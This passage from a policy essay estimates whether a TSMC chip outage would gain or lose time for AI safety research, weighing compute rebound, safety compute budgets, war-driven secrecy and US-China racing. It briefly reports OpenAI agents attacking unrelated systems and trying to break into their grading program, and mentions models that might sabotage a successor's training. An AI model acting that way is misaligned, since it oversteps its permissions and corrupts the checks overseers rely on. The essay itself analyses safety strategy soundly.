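In the earlier example, effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year. During a two-year halt it grows only ninefold, even with algorithms on trend, and ninefold growth would normally take 10.6 months. Researchers therefore get 24 months with models in that range instead of 10.6, a gain of 13.4 months. If the chip stock then catches up completely, the rebound takes back the same 13.4 months. If it closes half the gap on a log scale, the rebound takes back 6.7. The total is positive when

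*worth of a late month / worth of an early month < 1 / share of the gap that closes*

This assumes that safety researchers get as much done in a month of the outage as in a normal month. The table, which is a new calculation, relaxes that assumption. Each entry in the last three columns shows how many early months a late month can be worth before the outage does more harm than good.

| After chips return | Late months lost | Normal productivity in the outage | 75% of normal | 50% of normal |
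|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resumption | 0 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Old output, much better chip designs | 0.6 | 22 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Factory capacity doubled | 3.3 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Half the gap closed | 6.7 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Full catch-up | 13.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose a late month of safety work is worth three early ones and TSMC doubles its capacity during the halt. If researchers remain as productive as normal, the outage gains the equivalent of about three early months of safety work. At 75 per cent of normal productivity, it loses the equivalent of nearly three. Below 44 per cent, the outage is a net loss for safety even without a rebound, because researchers get less done in the 24 months than they would have in 10.6 normal months.

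With realistic chip designs and slower research, there would be no rebound, and the later stages would take longer than usual. Safety researchers would gain time both during the halt and in those later stages. In that case, their productivity during the halt matters more than the rebound.

Nobody has measured how much more a later month of the halt is worth for safety than an earlier one, and the answer depends on how advanced AI is when the halt begins. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) describes a critical window of capabilities in which efforts to reduce risk do the most good, and recommends moving through it slowly. A deliberate slowdown could target that window, but an outage would cause a delay at whatever level of capability AI had reached. If the halt began just as AI was taking over most AI research, its early months could be the most valuable.

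### The case that overhangs make delays harmful

Nora Belrose argues against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and she argues that it advances by trial and error on real models. She says a pause would restrict researchers to models they already know how to align fairly well. She compares a pause to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and relied on theory and toy experiments. She thinks much of that work was useless or misleading.

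Belrose's second argument is that hardware would keep improving during a pause. The computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, the jump in capability would leave researchers little time to correct mistakes between one model and the next.

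*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post drafted in the same year, replies that a pause directly provides time, so anyone who thinks an indirect effect outweighs this should have good evidence. For a pause to leave safety research worse off, capabilities would have to return almost to their old trend, and do so within months, because the slow takeoff that the rebound cuts short might last only a couple of years anyway. Researchers would also have to learn much more from stronger models, including lessons that still apply to dangerous ones.

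The post's author doubts that a rebound would be that fast, partly because a paused field would attract less money and fewer people, as AI Impacts also argues. Some of the missing work has to happen in sequence, so it might take nearly as long after a pause as it would have before.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that in three years Nvidia could release three new generations of chips, each about four times as good as the last, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. An equal gain from algorithms would bring the total to 4,096 times, and an eightfold rise in spending would bring it to about 32,000 times.

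The 64-fold estimate looks far too high even for a pause. It extrapolates from one Nvidia graphics card's speedup over its predecessor in running AI models, which is not the same as a gain in compute per dollar. Over three years, compute per dollar would grow 2.3-fold at Belrose's rate, or 3.3-fold at the 1.49-fold yearly gain that Epoch AI measured.

The two also disagreed about whether chipmakers would invest less during a pause, because the commenter expected chips to keep selling for video games and for running existing models. Another reader thought a pause limited to the largest training runs would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem, because most research and chip buying would continue.

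### What carries over to a chip outage

Very little of the hardware argument applies here, because chips would neither accumulate nor get cheaper. The 64-fold estimate assumes that TSMC makes all three new generations, each on a more advanced process, which it couldn't do with its fabs shut. If two years of stored designs make each chip 1.6 times as fast, three years would make it about twice as fast. Buyers would probably also pay more for each chip at first. Most of the commenter's algorithmic gains would come into use during the halt rather than after it.

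The post concedes that a sharp jump would be much less surprising if a pause held back only one input, such as hardware production, while everything else continued at the same speed. This helps the rebound argument, because a chip outage is close to that case. But the post adds that the outcome depends a good deal on which input is held back, and chips are hard to catch up on.

Another reader of the post preferred slowing chip factories to capping training runs, arguing that if a large factory opens five years late, nobody can make up the lost time as quickly as they could with software. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, which is too slow for the rebound that the overhang argument depends on.

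Belrose's argument about trial and error carries over better, since an outage would also make stronger models arrive more slowly. Her worries about enforcement mostly don't apply, because a laboratory can't evade a shortage by hiding its work or moving abroad.

### Safety research on a fixed stock of chips

An outage in 2027 would leave researchers with much better models to study than they had before GPT-3. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Researchers could study why for a long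 time without new chips.

Researchers can also do interpretability work, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, on existing systems. Belrose points out that they can read and change every part of a neural network, which they can't do with a brain. Slower releases of new models might help, because findings about a model would stay relevant for longer. The same is true of evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves.

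Work on institutions needs the fewest chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving the American government a better view of automated AI research, developing ways to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other, and strengthening society's ability to recover from disruptions caused by AI. Two more years would help with all three if officials had time to work on them.

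Researchers could not study stronger models until someone trained them. For example, a weak model may be unable to sabotage the training of its successor, so tests on it reveal little about whether a stronger one would try. Researchers can build artificial examples of such behaviour, but they can't be sure the lessons will apply to models that develop it on their own. The problem would ease a little as better algorithms and borrowed chips let developers train somewhat stronger models.

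Compute would be the other limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explained in August 2026 that some safety research needs a lot of it. Researchers need chips for large experiments, and developers need them to monitor AI systems while they run. AI companies also hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, which would take chips too.

Suppose a safety team has 100 chips and each AI researcher needs five. The team could run ten AI researchers and keep 50 chips for experiments. If its supply grew 2.6-fold in a year, it could run 20 and still have 160 chips for experiments. With a fixed supply, running 20 would leave no chips for experiments. More efficient models would help, but the teams working on capabilities would want the same chips.

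The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety, perhaps 25 per cent. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been equivalent to about 425,000 H100s. Companies would resist such a rule most strongly in an outage, when they could earn more from customers with every chip. Safety researchers at universities and non-profits would probably be the first to be outbid for compute.

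A shortage could also push developers toward either less safe or safer designs. The AI Futures Project's examples of safer but less efficient choices include using AI to monitor other AI and avoiding long chains of reasoning that people can't read. A developer short of chips has a stronger reason to reject both. But one reader of the overhang post thought a halt to larger models might lead developers to build agents from existing language models, whose reasoning people can partly follow.

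### War, secrecy and racing

An outage caused by a fuel shortage might leave safety teams working almost normally. In a war, the 50 per cent column of the table looks more realistic. Governments would want AI for military planning and cyber defence, and might take researchers as well as chips. They might also keep outside evaluators away from the most capable models.

American officials have already restricted access to AI models in peacetime. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A war would give officials a reason to go much further. Tighter security could make models harder to steal, but secrecy would make it harder for researchers at different companies to learn from each other's mistakes.

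The first new chips might go to the military too. AI Impacts explains that in the land speed record case, jet engines were at first only for military aircraft, and private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A similar rule for AI chips would slow commercial laboratories, but it might put the strongest systems where outsiders could not examine them.

The greatest harm could be the loss of cooperation between the United States and China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei praises American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A war over Taiwan would endanger such arrangements. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international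 agreement is probably necessary.

If he is right, a war could easily take away more time than the outage provides. If a war reduced the chance of the two countries agreeing to a five-year slowdown from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, the expected loss would be 15 months, more than the 13.4 early months gained in the example. These probabilities are invented, and a frightening crisis can also bring rivals together. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

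The two countries might also race when supply returned. A reader of AI Impacts' study of overhangs described how a pause could break down if one superpower neared a decisive advantage and the others felt forced to resume. Reopened factories could create the same fear of a rival's advantage. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* discusses a mathematical model of a two-player AI race in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for a rational agreement. Leaders who had just fought a war would probably think the winner's advantage was very large.

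The fear of China catching up might exceed the real danger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. Slower American progress would therefore slow China too, even though Chinese factories would keep making chips. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. The US government is therefore unlikely to feel safely ahead after a war.

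### The slowdown that AI researchers asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they wanted the option to buy time and did not call for a stop or a pause.

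A laboratory that slowed down alone for safety would fall behind its competitors, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma. An outage would partly avoid this problem because it would cut off every company that relies on TSMC at the same time, without requiring them to agree. But it would end when the blockading ships left or the fabs were repaired, whether or not the safety work was finished.

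Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. The example's 13.4-month delay is within that range. But he wants companies to keep training models while taking longer to make each one safe, with independent evaluators checking their work. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for interpretability, testing and what he calls "operational excellence". An outage would cut compute for all uses, including this work.

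In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Lifland modelled the effects, and his median estimates are very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
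| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These delays are much shorter than the one an outage could cause, but more of the extra time would come late, when AI was already helping to build its successors. If a late month is worth four early ones, a delay of 3.5 to 5 late months is worth 14 to 20 early months. That is at least as much as the two-year outage provides in the example, and it would not take a war to get it.

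People who want a slowdown disagree about how much is enough. Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calls the 14-day offer wholly inadequate and thinks developers need to stop. The AI Futures Project's AI 2040: Plan A, described in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, has the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. The pause would last about as long as the outage considered here, but the two governments would choose when it began and could prepare for its end.

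### Preparing for the return of supply

Governments and companies could keep more of the value of a delay by limiting how quickly developers used the new chips. The simplest way is to cap the size of training runs and raise the cap gradually. Stein-Perlman prefers a ceiling that rises over time to one that suddenly disappears. If the world's chip stock grew eightfold in a year but the largest training run could grow only fourfold a year, that run would take 18 months to grow eightfold.

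Belrose objects that even a gradual end to a pause lets training compute grow faster than it would have without the pause. She also thinks politicians are unlikely to follow a careful schedule. Her first objection applies to an outage only if chip production actually rebounds. A more serious problem is that developers could use the spare chips to run experiments and AI researchers instead. In Lifland's model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

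Limiting the total compute used for capabilities research would avoid this problem. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5 per cent for capabilities research. A government could adjust these shares as chips arrived. If the total stock grew eightfold and the government halved the share for capabilities research, the compute used for that research would grow only fourfold. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on research compute with a progressive tax below it, and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop.

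The AI Futures Project concedes that fixed shares provide most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is least useful. Safety research would also be hard to publish in wartime, because companies and governments would worry about revealing how their models work. A longer waiting period, perhaps nine months, would have more effect if AI research sped up suddenly. Auditors would then have to look at what the newest models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

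Governments would find it easier to agree on any rules before the chips arrive. Fist and colleagues want governments to define in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research becomes too risky, and say their preferred approach will be impossible without preparation. Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* by Alaga and Schuett, a developer would pause some of its work whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers would be notified. Both proposals require companies and governments to trust each other enough to share bad news.

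Verification would be hard, but an outage might make one part of it easier. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles for Cold War arms control treaties, whereas nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions. New chips would be easier to count because they would come from a small number of known factories. Governments could agree on a delivery schedule and reserve part of each shipment for safety research.

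A delivery schedule would not cover the chips that developers already had or the better algorithms they found during the halt. It would cover Chinese factories only if China agreed. Any government that had paid to rebuild chip production would be under pressure to use the new chips immediately.
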